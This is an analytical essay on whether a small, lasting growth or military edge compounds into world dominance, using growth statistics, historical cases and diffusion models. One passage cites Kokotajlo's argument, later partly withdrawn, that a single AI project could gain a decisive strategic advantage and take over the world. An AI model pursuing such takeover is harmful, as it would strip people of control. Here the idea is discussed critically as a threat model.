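# Whether a small, lasting economic or military advantage grows into dominance

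## The claim and its arithmetic

Economic growth compounds because each year's growth adds to the total from which the next year's grows. Two countries whose growth rates differ only slightly will therefore differ a good deal in economic size after a few generations. Armies, fleets and weapons research all draw on what an economy produces, so a country that stays a little ahead for long enough might end up with so many more resources than its rivals that they could no longer resist it.

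In short, the claim is that a power with a lasting edge of about half a percent over its adversaries can crush them within a century. It is appealing because it draws on a true observation, that people underestimate compounding. If the claim were true, governments would have reason to treat tiny differences in growth as matters of survival. A small head start in a technology that raises growth, as artificial intelligence may, would deserve the same alarm.

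The claim needs five premises:

1. The edge compounds: this year's advantage makes next year's larger.
2. The edge lasts for the whole century.
3. Rivals cannot copy whatever produces it.
4. Rivals do not combine against the leader.
5. Greater resources bring dominance.

Premises 2 and 3 overlap, because an edge often ends when rivals copy its source. But it can also end without any copying, for example through a civil war or a shrinking workforce. Arithmetic can settle only the premise that the edge compounds, and the answer depends on what the half percent measures.

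### Half a percent of what

Suppose that the leader simply starts out 0.5 percent larger, with an output of 100.5 against the rival's 100. If both economies then grow by 2 percent a year, they stand at about 728.1 and 724.5 after a century. The absolute gap has grown sevenfold, from 0.5 to 3.6, which may look like divergence, yet the leader is still exactly 0.5 percent larger. The general formula is:

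lead after t years = initial lead × ((1 + leader's growth rate) / (1 + rival's growth rate))^t

where "lead" means the leader's size divided by the rival's. With equal growth rates the fraction equals 1, and the lead never changes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, makes the same point with real countries: an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times as large for as long as both grow at the same exponential rate. As a statement about a one-off difference in size, then, the claim is false, and waiting longer than a century would not help.

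A growth differential, the difference between two countries' yearly growth rates in percentage points, behaves quite differently. If the leader grows by 2.5 percent a year and the rival by 2 percent, the fraction in the formula is 1.025/1.02, and the lead rises by 0.49 percent every year. Over a century, that multiplies it by 1.63. Assuming that the lead rises by exactly 0.5 percent a year is simpler and gives almost the same result, 1.65.

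Half a percent could also describe fighting power: the leader's forces get 0.5 percent more effect out of the same number of soldiers or the same budget. An army of 200,000 then fights as if it had 201,000. This advantage also stays fixed unless the leader's training and weapons keep improving faster than the rival's, or victories bring in new territory and taxes. If the leader's forces improve 0.5 percent faster every year, the arithmetic is the same as for output. If conquest funds further conquest, the compounding comes almost entirely from the captured resources, because the leader has to win before anything can compound, and the equivalent of 1,000 extra soldiers in 200,000 will rarely decide who wins.

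Only a yearly differential gives the claim a chance.

### Leads and dominance

There are two ways to measure a lead, and they are easy to confuse. The relative lead is the leader's output or capability divided by the rival's, so a value of 1.65 means the leader is 65 percent larger. The clock-time lead is how long the rival needs to reach the leader's current level. If the rival grows at a steady yearly rate g, the clock-time lead in years is ln(relative lead) / ln(1 + g). A relative lead of 1.65 is therefore a clock-time lead of 25 years if the rival grows at 2 percent a year, 50 years at 1 percent, and just over five years at 10 percent, the rate China managed in its fastest decades.

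Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to take over the world even if progress were gradual. In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of the argument, which had conflated a lead measured in ideas with one measured in years. The post's analogy is two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

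Dominance means the ability to impose one's will on all rivals, even if they combine. The largest power in the world may be far from having it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" is close in meaning. According to the definition Forethought quotes, an actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Kokotajlo points out that an actor with this capability may be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or may try and fail through bad luck.

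Neither definition includes a number, so any calculation has to assume a threshold. One candidate is half of world output, when the leader produces as much as everyone else combined. That is closer to a minimum for dominance than a guarantee of it. By Forethought's count, the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, and many governments still defy them.

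Against a single rival, a tenfold lead is a reasonable stand-in. Kokotajlo borrows the Elo rating from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90 percent of the time, and guesses that Germany stood about 400 points above Poland in 1939. In Elo's formula 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. If one assumes, crudely, that the odds in a war follow the ratio of strength, then a power needs ten times its opponent's strength to be about 90 percent sure of winning. A lead of 1.65 gives it 62 percent. (Whether larger economies do win wars in anything like this proportion is a separate matter, and belongs to premise 5.)

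### What a century of compounding yields

If two powers start equal and one grows 0.5 percent a year relative to the other, it will be 16 percent larger after 30 years and about 65 percent larger after a century (1.005^100 ≈ 1.65). It will take 139 years to reach twice its rival's size and about 460 years (ln 10 / ln 1.005) to reach ten times. Reaching ten times in a century would require an edge of about 2.3 percent a year, between four and five times the one in the claim.

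The result is even weaker when the country is compared with the rest of the world combined instead of one rival. The United States has about 25 percent of world output, or one third as much as everyone else together. If that ratio rose by 0.5 percent a year, it would reach 0.55 after a century, which is a share of about 35 percent. The country would reach half of world output after about 220 years and 90 percent after about 660 years.

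| Yearly rise in relative size | Lead over an initially equal rival after 100 years | Share of world output after 100 years, from 25 percent | Years from 25 percent to half of world output | Years from equality to a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 1.65 | 35 percent | 220 | 462 |
| 1 percent | 2.70 | 47 percent | 110 | 231 |
| 2 percent | 7.24 | 71 percent | 55 | 116 |
| 2.33 percent | 10.0 | 77 percent | 48 | 100 |

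The rate matters a great deal. With an edge of 2 percent a year, compounding alone would almost be enough to support the claim, and the striking examples of compounding that people remember probably involve rates around that high or higher.

Small differences in growth do have large effects on living standards, which may be another reason the claim sounds right. Economist Writing Every Day's *The Cumulative Effect of Small Changes in Economic Growth* (2024) calculates how rich the United States would be if its growth per person since 1800, which averaged 1.42 percent a year, had been slightly lower. With growth one percentage point lower, Americans would be about as well off as Bolivians, whose country ranks 116th of 169. With growth a quarter of a point lower, they would be about as well off as people in Spain, which ranks 34th and is still a rich country. Over more than two centuries, that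 quarter of a point compounds to a factor of about 1.7, much the same as half a point over one century. A gap of this size affects wages and pensions long before it affects whether one country could conquer another.

### Two cases of half a point

The standard long-run figures come from the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. Its current version, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. The United States and Britain make a good test. In 1870 output per person was $4,803 in the United States and $5,829 in Britain, in 2011 prices and adjusted for differences in the cost of living. By 1973 it was $26,602 in the United States and $19,168 in Britain. It grew by an average of about 1.7 percent a year in the United States over those 103 years and about 1.2 percent in Britain. That difference of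 almost exactly half a percentage point took the United States from 18 percent behind Britain to 39 percent ahead.

The half-point edge is real, but its exact size is uncertain, and a contemporary could hardly have measured it. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, which republishes the series, warns that no official statistics fully cover the components of output before 1900. It also says that the project's researchers changed the British series for 1908 to 1950 to fit a newer comparison of American and British incomes. In Maddison's older estimates, the differential is nearly 0.6 points. An error of 10 percent in the 1870 comparison would shift the differential by about 0.1 points.

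Output per person measures prosperity, but total output matters more for power. Maddison's estimates put the total output of the United States and Britain almost level in 1870. By 1973 the American total was more than five times the British one, largely because the American population had grown from about 40 million to 212 million while Britain's had less than doubled. Over the same period American output grew about 0.9 points a year faster than world output, nearly twice the edge in the claim, and the American share of world output rose from 9 percent to 22 percent. Few large countries have ever done better over a century, yet in 1973 the Soviet Union, with a little over two fifths of American output, could still hold the United States in check.

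Britain and France after Napoleon fit the terms of the claim even better, as old enemies of equal size. On Maddison's estimates, their economies produced $36 billion and $35 billion in 1820, at 1990 prices. British output then grew by 1.98 percent a year until 1913 and French output by 1.52 percent. After 93 years, this gap of nearly half a percentage point had left Britain's economy 55 percent larger than France's. By then Britain was France's partner against Germany, whose economy had grown faster than either and was now slightly larger than Britain's. Britain's faster growth relative to France also came entirely from population, since output per person grew a little faster in France.

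A difference in average growth rates does not always reflect a steady advantage. Macmillan's *Why Growth Rates Differ*, a textbook chapter, uses Japan and Mexico to show how much small differences in growth matter. Since 1820, output per person has grown by 1.9 percent a year in Japan and 1.3 percent in Mexico, which started somewhat richer. But most of the difference came from a single burst of growth, not a steady edge of 0.6 points. On Maddison's estimates, Japan was still poorer per person than Mexico in 1950, five years after its defeat in the Second World War, and by 1973 it had more than twice Mexico's output per person.

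### From a clear lead to dominance

Total output may understate what a lead is worth. Part of what a country produces goes to feeding, policing and administering its own population, and only the rest can be used abroad. Michael Beckley, a political scientist, therefore proposes multiplying GDP by GDP per person, which ranks large, poor countries lower than GDP alone does. If two powers have equal populations and one produces 1.65 times as much as the other, it also produces 1.65 times as much per person, so its score on Beckley's index is about 2.7 times as high.

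That is still less than some leads that have failed to bring dominance. In *The Topography of Geopolitics*, Shaw, a New Zealand Army officer, applies the index to the Maddison figures and finds the United States 4.2 times as strong as China in 2018. The American lead was even larger over Japan in the Second World War and over the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Shaw reasonably regards all three as serious challengers. A power that started level with its rival and gained half a percent a year in output per person would need about 144 years to reach the lead the United States had over China in 2018, and that lead did not put the United States close to dominating China.

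Shaw notes that on the Composite Index of National Capability, a widely used measure that combines population, industry and military strength, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the late 1960s and was still ahead when it collapsed. When respectable measures disagree about which of two superpowers is stronger, an edge of half a percent in "power" has no clear meaning. The sums use output instead, because half a percent more output does have a clear meaning.

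The claim is most plausible when the lead is measured in years. Growing half a percent a year faster than a rival for a century produces a relative lead of 1.65, which puts the leader about 25 years ahead if the rival grows at 2 percent a year. Kokotajlo argues that a 30-year lead would have been enough to take over the world at several moments in the industrial era. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter aircraft could have shot down those of 30 years earlier, limited only by their ammunition. These are good examples, and if Kokotajlo is right, the lead built up over the century is only a few years short of enough.

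A country that is 25 years behind in output is seldom 25 years behind in weapons. Britain took about two decades to reach the American income per person of 1973, but in 1973 its submarines already carried American Polaris missiles, which no navy had in 1953. Comparing fleets of different dates therefore works only when the opponent has none of the newer technology. Kokotajlo grants that no industrial power ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. There were always several near the front, and they kept one another in check. The 25-year lead helps the leader only if rivals cannot copy, which is premise 3 and does not follow from compounding.

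If nothing amplifies it, an edge of half a percent grows into a clear lead within a century but remains far from dominance. Reaching dominance would take centuries, and the edge would have to last that long. The claim therefore depends on something that amplifies the edge. Forethought examines one candidate, growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. RAND, the American research institute, describes feedback loops through which an early lead in AI could reinforce itself.

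## Whether an edge can last a century

A country that grows half a percentage point a year faster than its rival takes a century to build a 65 percent lead. In that time it will go through several generations of governments and industries, and probably some wars. Economists have tested something close to the assumption that a growth advantage lasts by checking whether the countries that grow fastest in one decade also grow fastest in the next, and most do not.

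### Fast growers seldom stay fast

In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) asked whether China and India could keep up their extraordinary growth. Using the Penn World Table, a standard database of national accounts, they calculated how fast output per person grew in up to 142 countries in each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s, then correlated each decade's growth with the next decade's. The correlations were between 0.24 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 would mean that past growth doesn't predict later growth at all and 1 that it predicts it perfectly. A decade's growth therefore predicts at most 13 percent of the variation in growth over the following decade. Growth over twenty years predicts growth over the next twenty only slightly better.

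Pritchett and Summers find that a country that grows much faster than average in one period usually falls most of the way back in the next, which they call regression to the mean. Based on the average of their coefficients, a country that beats the average growth rate by half a percentage point a year in the first decade can expect to beat it by about 0.16 points in the second, 0.09 in the third and 0.03 in the fourth. These add up to a lead of about 8 percent, compared with 65 percent if the half-point edge lasted a century.

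Low correlations need not mean that the underlying advantages are short-lived. A country might have a permanent edge of half a point that good and bad luck hides from view. But in that case its growth in the 1960s would correlate with its growth in the 1990s just as strongly as with its growth in the 1970s. In the figures of Pritchett and Summers, the correlation averages 0.33 between neighbouring decades, 0.19 when one decade lies between them and 0.07 when two do. Most of what carries over from one decade to the next has apparently gone within about 30 years. (The last average rests on only two pairs of decades, and most of the countries are developing ones.)

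*Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer, Pritchett and Summers, 1993) had already found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 between countries' growth rates in one decade and the next. The factors economists usually credit for growth, such as schooling and political stability, are much more stable, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 across decades, so they cannot explain such large changes in growth. Luck is part of the explanation. In the 1980s, shocks such as a fall in the price of a country's exports explained more of the variation in growth than policy did, though policy explained more in the 1970s.

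A stronger objection to the claim is that good institutions may determine how rich a country is relative to others, while worldwide technical progress sets the pace at which they all grow. If so, a country that improves its institutions grows faster only until it reaches its new relative position. After that it stays richer than it would have been but grows at the same rate as everyone else. Relative incomes do behave this way. Easterly and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between countries' output per person in 1960 and in 1988, despite turbulent growth between those years.

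This distinction also matters when a boom ends, because regression to the mean ends the edge but only sometimes erases the lead. In a commentary on the later paper, the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh compares Taiwan and South Korea with Brazil, which grew equally fast from 1960 to 1980. All three then slowed down. But Taiwan and South Korea went from about 15 percent of American output per worker in 1960 to about 75 percent in 2010, while Brazil ended up almost where it had started.

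### Sudden stops

Booms often end abruptly. Pritchett and Summers list 28 episodes in which output per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, which is slightly inflated because their method cannot detect episodes shorter than eight. Of the 21 that had ended by 2010, 19 ended in a slowdown. Median growth after an episode was 2.1 percent, close to the world average. Brazil's output per person grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980 and then by almost nothing for 22 years, which no forecaster in 1980 expected.

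Pritchett and Summers found that, excluding China and India, growth persisted less in large countries than in small ones, so size does not protect a country's growth advantage. They also found that booms last longer than slumps. Since 1980, countries with above-average growth kept about 44 percent of their advantage into the next period, while slow growers kept only 7 percent of their disadvantage. That helps a leader somewhat, but it also means that a rival in a slump will probably recover.

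Hsieh's main objection is that statistics alone cannot forecast a country's growth. In 2010 China produced only 17 percent as much per worker as the United States, so it had decades of catching up ahead, and no country of its size had ever grown so fast. Both sides have been partly right. Pritchett and Summers's regression implied that Chinese growth per person would fall from almost 10 percent a year to about 5 percent in the decade to 2023 and 3.3 percent in the decade after. In *How severe is China's growth slowdown (in historical perspective)?*, the economist Branko Milanovic puts growth per person at about 7 percent a decade ago and slightly under 5 percent in the last three years. China has slowed a great deal, though later than the regression implied, and it still grows faster than nine countries in ten.

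### Rich countries

The power in the claim is presumably rich already, and rich countries grow much more steadily. Pritchett's *Understanding Patterns of Economic Growth* (2000) found that the standard deviation of average growth rates since 1960 was about one percentage point among industrial countries and two among developing ones. A single constant growth rate accounts for 95 percent of the movement in output per person in the median industrial country, against 67 percent in the median developing one. Pritchett and Summers show that in Denmark, the extreme case, extending the growth rate from around the First World War would have predicted output per person of $23,212 in 2010, when the actual figure was $23,513.

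Denmark's growth did persist, but at a rate that all the rich countries share. Because Denmark was growing at about the average rate, extrapolation and regression to the mean gave the same forecast. Countries that fall behind also drop out of the group. Pritchett (2016), in *Institutions, growth accelerations and growth collapses*, compares rich countries to Tolstoy's happy families, all alike, and adds that economists define the group partly by this likeness. Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890, but it failed to keep up, so nobody counts it among the steady growers.

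Differences in growth between rich countries do not persist reliably. Among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Easterly and colleagues found a high correlation between growth in the 1960s and the 1970s, but none between the 1970s and the 1980s. For 16 industrial countries since 1870, growth before the First World War had a correlation of about 0.4 with growth from 1913 to 1950. The correlation was negative between 1913–1950 and the post-war boom, then positive again between the boom and the years after 1973. The two world wars explain much of this, since the countries they ruined had the most to rebuild, but a century without such interruptions would be unusual.

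The United States is the most relevant test. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, compiled output per person for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. American growth averaged 1.4 percent a year from 1901 to 1930, against 1.2 percent in the OECD. Over the next three periods of roughly 30 years, it averaged 2.2 percent against 2.0, 2.5 against 2.9, and 1.5 against 1.4. In what people often call the American century, the United States never outgrew other rich countries by more than 0.2 points a year over one of these periods, and in one it grew more slowly.

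The case for a lasting edge is better for total output, because population growth drove most of America's gain on Britain and all of Britain's gain on France. Easterly and colleagues found that labour force growth persists much more than output growth. A country that attracts immigrants for a century could plausibly keep a half-point advantage in growth over a rival that does not. That edge depends on birth rates and immigration laws, and either can change within a generation.

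### Half a point against luck

Suppose that a country has a permanent growth edge of half a percentage point a year over a rival. Suppose also that the growth differential varies by chance, so that its average over a decade has a standard deviation of 1.5 points around the true edge, and that each decade is independent of the last. Over ten decades the luck partly cancels out, and the standard deviation of the century's average falls to 1.5/√10, or about 0.47 points, which is almost as large as the edge. Bad luck outweighs the edge if the century's average falls more than 0.5/0.47, or about 1.05, standard deviations below its mean. If that average is normally distributed, the chance of this is about 15 percent.

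| Years | Median lead | Range of the middle two thirds of outcomes | Chance of being behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.90 to 1.22 | 37 percent |
| 50 | 1.28 | 0.92 to 1.80 | 23 percent |
| 100 | 1.65 | 1.03 to 2.65 | 15 percent |
| 200 | 2.72 | 1.39 to 5.3 | 7 percent |

By the same calculation, a country with no edge at all has a 15 percent chance of finishing the century at least 1.65 times as large as an equal rival. If ten countries have no edge over the world average and their luck is independent, there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one ends up that far ahead of the average. So some country will usually seem to have had a lasting edge, even if none did. The half-point gap between the United States and Britain proves little by itself, because 16 industrial countries make 120 pairs, and some were bound to show a similar gap. Establishing a half-point edge with the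 usual 95 percent confidence would take about 350 years of data.

The assumption of 1.5 points is, if anything, too low, which favors the claim. Müller and colleagues estimate how far a country's output per person drifts from the common path of the rich countries over 50 years. For the median OECD country the standard deviation is 0.44 log points, enough to multiply or divide its relative income by about 1.55. For the United States it is 0.39. An edge of half a point a year adds only 0.25 over the same period. Converted into decades, the American figure is about 1.7 points, and that of Australia, the steadiest country in the sample, is 1.5. Two countries that do not move closely together will drift apart by more than either drifts from the common path. The decades are probably not independent either. If luck in one decade has a correlation of 0.3 with luck in the next, the chance that the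 country with the edge is behind after a century rises from 15 to 21 percent.

Luck could also leave a country with a true edge well above 1.65. But the country has less than a one in 10,000 chance of reaching the tenfold lead used here as a proxy for dominance over a single rival.

It is harder to tell whether any country has a permanent edge. The model of Müller and colleagues cannot settle this, because they assume that all countries eventually share one growth rate. They have good reason to assume it, since forecasting each country from its own past alone put South Korea at more than six times American output per person in a hundred years, a result they call unreasonable. They find that countries' positions change slowly. An American deviation from the common path has a half-life of about 400 years, although their starting assumptions already favoured long half-lives. A lead may well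 last for centuries, but the faster growth that built it is much more fragile.

### Why leaders might slow down

In the cases discussed so far, a country's edge ends because its luck changes or it reaches its new position. Some historians and social scientists argue that success itself gradually weakens the edge.

Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), blamed the decline of great powers on what he called imperial overstretch. A leading power takes on commitments around the world while it is strong. As others catch up, it has to spend more of its income to defend these commitments, which leaves less for the investment its future strength depends on. Kennedy's main examples include Habsburg Spain and Britain around 1900, and he suggested that the United States might be next.

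Joseph Nye replied in *Bound to Lead* (1990) that the American share of world output had been abnormally high in 1945, when much of the industrial world lay in ruins, and that most of its later fall came from other countries recovering. American military spending was also a smaller share of output in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The Soviet Union, which spent well over a tenth of its output on its armed forces, collapsed soon afterwards, so Kennedy's mechanism of overstretch may be sound even if he applied it to the wrong country. Japan stagnated for many years after 1990 while spending around 1 percent of its output on its military, which shows that a challenger can falter without overstretch.

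In the data of Easterly and colleagues, countries that invest an additional 1 percent of output grow about 0.07 percentage points faster a year. At that rate, military spending would have to displace investment worth about 7 percent of output to cancel a growth edge of half a percentage point. This correlation across countries may not hold for any one of them, but it suggests that only a very heavy military burden could cancel such an edge.

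Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that the costs of dominance rise faster than the income that supports them. The leading country pays for an international order that benefits its allies at little cost to them, its rivals copy its techniques, and its own citizens come to prefer consumption to investment. Carla Norrlof disagrees in *America's Global Advantage* (2010). She argues that the United States gets back more than it pays, because the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency, the size of the American market and American military power reinforce one another. If Norrlof is right, leadership can prolong an edge. The balance of costs and benefits probably differs from one leading country to another, and neither book gives a figure in points of growth to compare with the half point.

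Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that growth slows in stable societies as they accumulate cartels, unions and trade associations, which defend their members' share of income and resist new methods. War and defeat destroy these groups, which would explain why West Germany and Japan grew so quickly after 1945 and Britain so slowly.

Pritchett's figures fit Olson's theory well, but ordinary catch-up growth explains them equally well. The five slowest-growing industrial countries after 1960 were New Zealand, Switzerland, the United States, Sweden and Australia. None of them had suffered defeat, occupation or revolution in the twentieth century, and all five were already among the richest countries in 1960, with little left to catch up on. Olson's theory also implies that the United States should fall steadily further behind the countries that had a fresh start after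 the war. It grew more slowly than they did until 1990, but since then it has grown slightly faster than the OECD average. The groups that Olson described surely do some harm, but the harm does not seem to accumulate without limit.

### Rankings and empires over the very long run

The best-known evidence that early advantages last is *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), in which Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong score the territories of today's countries on the technologies used there in 1000 BC, at the start of the Christian era and in AD 1500. Each score predicts the next, and the score for 1500 predicts income today. If a head start can matter for 500 years or more, it seems plausible that one could last a century.

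William Thompson and Kentaro Sakuwa answered them in *Another, Simpler Look*, which ranks eight world regions at 16 dates between 8000 BC and AD 2003. They used an index of social complexity for the early dates and Maddison's estimates of output per person for the later ones. The rankings stay similar for a while and then change. The 1820 ranking is fairly close to that of 2003, but the correlation between the rankings of 1000 BC and 2003 is −0.36. Much of the change comes from North America and Australasia, which ranked last in 1500 and first by the late nineteenth century, after European settlers had taken them over.

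Comin, Easterly and Gong allowed for such migrations by tracing people's ancestry instead of their location. When Thompson and Sakuwa make a similar correction, the correlation with 2003 rises to 0.21 for 1000 BC and 0.62 for 1500. The figure for 1500 is fairly good evidence of persistence, though with only eight regions it could be due to chance.

Neither side has strong data. Eight of the 24 technologies on the list for 1500 are military, including three measures of naval strength, which favours the Europeans who were about to build overseas empires. Thompson and Sakuwa admit that Maddison's early figures could be called fabrications, though systematic ones. As a check, they rank regions by their share of the world's 25 largest cities. On that measure, a pattern centred on Mesopotamia lasted from 3700 to 2000 BC, and another stretching from the Mediterranean to East Asia lasted about two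 thousand years before the industrial West displaced it.

Even if Comin, Easterly and Gong are entirely right, their result concerns how regions rank, not whether the leader grows faster. A region can stay in first place for a thousand years while growing at the same rate as the others. If western Europe had grown half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world since 1500, its relative income would have risen more than tenfold by now. In Maddison's figures, its income per person rose from about 1.3 times Asia's in 1500 to about five times in 2003, which means it grew a little under 0.3 points a year faster. That is one of the largest and longest divergences on record, and Asia has been closing the gap since the 1970s.

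The lifespans of empires give a cruder measure of how long power lasts. The political scientist Rein Taagepera used historical maps to measure how much land each empire held over time. Samuel Arbesman used these data in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) to study 41 empires from before AD 600. They lasted about 220 years on average, and an old empire was no more likely to collapse in a given year than a young one. At that rate, an empire of any age has a 63 percent chance of surviving another century. Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied a larger set of pre-modern states in *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023) and found that the risk of collapse did increase with age for about the first two centuries. Either way, surviving for a century is common. But survival requires much less than outgrowing every rival, and many empires lasted for generations after they had stopped gaining ground.

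### A small edge for the runner-up

A leader can also lose its edge because a rival gains one. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a RAND paper, applies this to the race for advanced AI. Brian Jackson expects accidents and misuse to become a normal part of relying on AI, so a country's long-term advantage depends on how much benefit is left after subtracting the damage. A country that loses the initial race but handles accidents better could eventually pull ahead. It might also learn from the winner's mistakes, and a country that stayed out of the race would have no development costs to recover.

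Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that gets the technology later but suffers 5 percent less damage. In one case, the benefits slightly exceed the costs, and the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. In another, the costs slightly exceed the benefits, so the winner loses a little every year while the runner-up gains a little.

The example is hypothetical, and its result depends heavily on costs and benefits being nearly equal. If both countries receive a yearly benefit b, the winner bears a yearly cost c, and the runner-up starts T years later but bears only 0.95c, their accumulated gains become equal T × (b − 0.95c) / (0.05c) years after the winner starts. With a two-year delay, the runner-up catches up after about six years if c is 90 percent of b, 42 years if it is 50 percent, and about 360 years if it is 10 percent. In a world where AI is mostly beneficial, a 5 percent advantage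 in managing accidents is worth very little.

Like the original claim, Jackson's argument depends on the advantage lasting. A runner-up's better safety practices may last no longer as an advantage than a leader's faster growth, especially if the leader can adopt those practices.

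## How the spread of technology limits a lead

Countries copy many things from each other besides safety practices. They adopt most of what makes an economy productive, from crop varieties to accounting software, within a generation or two of its invention, usually with the inventor's consent. Economists call this diffusion, the spread of technology by any channel from those who developed it to others. Because of diffusion, premise 3, that rivals cannot copy whatever produces the edge, is false in most cases. But copying takes time, and if it takes long enough, the leader may still keep its edge for a century.

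### Open channels

Some technology spreads through trade in goods. A country that imports a better machine benefits from the research behind it without doing that research itself, and its engineers can take the machine apart to learn how it works. Toyota developed its first car engine in the 1930s by dismantling a Chevrolet.

Such effects are easier to illustrate than to measure. *Knowledge Spillovers, Trade, and FDI* (Keller 2021) surveys three decades of attempts. An influential 1995 study of 22 mostly rich countries found that countries were more productive if they imported from countries that did a lot of research. Keller later replaced the real trade shares with random numbers and got equally strong results. Studies of individual factories are more convincing. In the 1970s Chile cut its tariffs, which had often exceeded 100 percent, to a uniform 10 percent, and factories that now faced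 foreign competition became 3 to 10 percent more productive. Chilean factories that started exporting between 1996 and 2007 became 15 to 25 percent more productive, though an earlier study of Colombia, Mexico and Morocco had found no such gain.

Foreign companies also train local workers, who may take what they learn to local employers. In Venezuela, however, domestic factories became almost 3 percent less productive when the foreign share of their industry's employment rose from zero to 10 percent, possibly because the foreign companies took their customers. Keller considers the methods of early studies flawed and concludes from later work that both trade and foreign investment transfer a good deal of knowledge.

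Publications can spread technology without trade, but only to people who can read them. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) examines which countries took up the steam-age technologies of the late nineteenth century. Only countries and colonies with technical literature in a language their people read shifted towards the industries that these technologies helped most. Japan made this shift only after its government had put vast amounts of technical knowledge into Japanese.

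Migrants carry tacit knowledge, the know-how that documents do not convey. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685, thousands of French Huguenots settled in Brandenburg-Prussia. The economist Erik Hornung found in 2014 that textile workshops in 1802 were more productive in the towns where more Huguenots had settled.

An adversary gains less technology through these channels than a trading partner does. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced machinery to the Soviet bloc, and few Western companies built factories there. The Soviet Union could still read Western journals, buy equipment through third countries, and steal technology.

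### Why followers can grow faster

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries that industrialise late often do so faster than their predecessors, and in a different way. Germany broadly followed England's path but did not have to reinvent the steam engine. Economists call the result catch-up growth. A country with less advanced technology can adopt what others have discovered, which is usually quicker and cheaper than discovering something new.

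Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, turned this idea into an equation:

dA/dt = c(h) × (T − A)

Here T is the level of technology a country would have if new techniques spread instantly, and A is the level it actually uses. Each year the country closes a fraction c(h) of the gap between A and T, and this fraction rises with the country's education level, h. The evidence for this link came from American farming, where better-educated farmers adopted new methods earlier because they could judge which ones were promising.

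Suppose that T grows by 2 percent a year. When A is far behind, closing even a small fraction of the gap each year makes A grow faster than 2 percent, so the percentage gap narrows. A then slows down because there is less left to adopt, until both grow at the same rate and T stays a constant percentage above A. That percentage equals T's growth rate divided by c, the fraction of the gap that the country closes each year. If c is 10 percent, T settles 20 percent above A.

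Nelson and Phelps also give a simpler model, in which a country always uses the frontier technology of a fixed number of years ago. The lead in years is then constant by assumption, and the relative lead is larger when the frontier advances faster.

In modern growth models, the spread of technology also explains why better institutions raise a country's relative income but not its long-run growth rate. In Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson's model (*Technology and Economic Development*, 2026), a country that kept growing more slowly than the world frontier would eventually fall so far behind that adopting foreign technology would become very easy, and its growth would speed up again.

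### The ceiling on a lead

The same reasoning applies to two powers that both innovate. Let x be the natural logarithm of the relative lead, so that x = 0 when the powers are equal. Each year the leader's edge adds a to x, and diffusion removes a fraction d of x:

dx/dt = a − d·x

While the lead is small, diffusion removes almost nothing, so the lead grows at nearly the full rate a. As the lead grows, the rival has more to copy, so diffusion removes more. The two effects cancel out at x = a/d, where the lead stops growing. If the two sides start equal, the lead at time t is x(t) = (a/d)(1 − e^(−dt)).

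With an edge of half a percent (a = 0.005) and diffusion of 2 percent a year (d = 0.02), x settles at 0.25, a lead of about 28 percent. With d = 0.05, it settles at 0.1, a lead of 10 to 11 percent. The leader keeps innovating faster than its rival, but the two then grow at the same rate because the rival makes up the difference by copying. If both grow at 2 percent a year, the rival stays about 13 years behind with d = 0.02 and five years behind with d = 0.05. Without diffusion, it would be 25 years behind after a century and would keep falling further back.

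The result depends little on the exact form of the equation. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) solve Nelson and Phelps's equation for countries that innovate as well as copy, and find a ceiling of 1 + a/d, which is a lead of 25 percent when d is 2 percent. They also solve a version in which copying becomes harder when the leader is very far ahead. The ceiling is then 1/(1 − a/d), which is a lead of 33 percent with the same values.

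If output per person had kept growing half a percentage point a year faster in the United States than in Britain after 1973, the American lead would have grown from 39 percent to about 74 percent by 2018. On the Maddison Project's figures, it was about 45 percent. A single pair of countries proves little, but this result is consistent with a limit on how large a lead can grow.

Diffusion also keeps a small advantage from outweighing luck over time. Without diffusion, a power with a true edge of half a point becomes steadily less likely to be behind its rival. If diffusion removes 2 percent of the gap each year, the same amount of luck leaves the rival ahead about 15 percent of the time, no matter how many years pass.

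### What would remove the ceiling

If d is close to zero, the lead compounds with almost no slowing from diffusion. With an edge of half a percent, diffusion would have to be slower than about 0.2 percent a year for the ceiling to reach the tenfold lead used here to represent dominance over one rival. Even then, the lead would take many centuries to approach ten.

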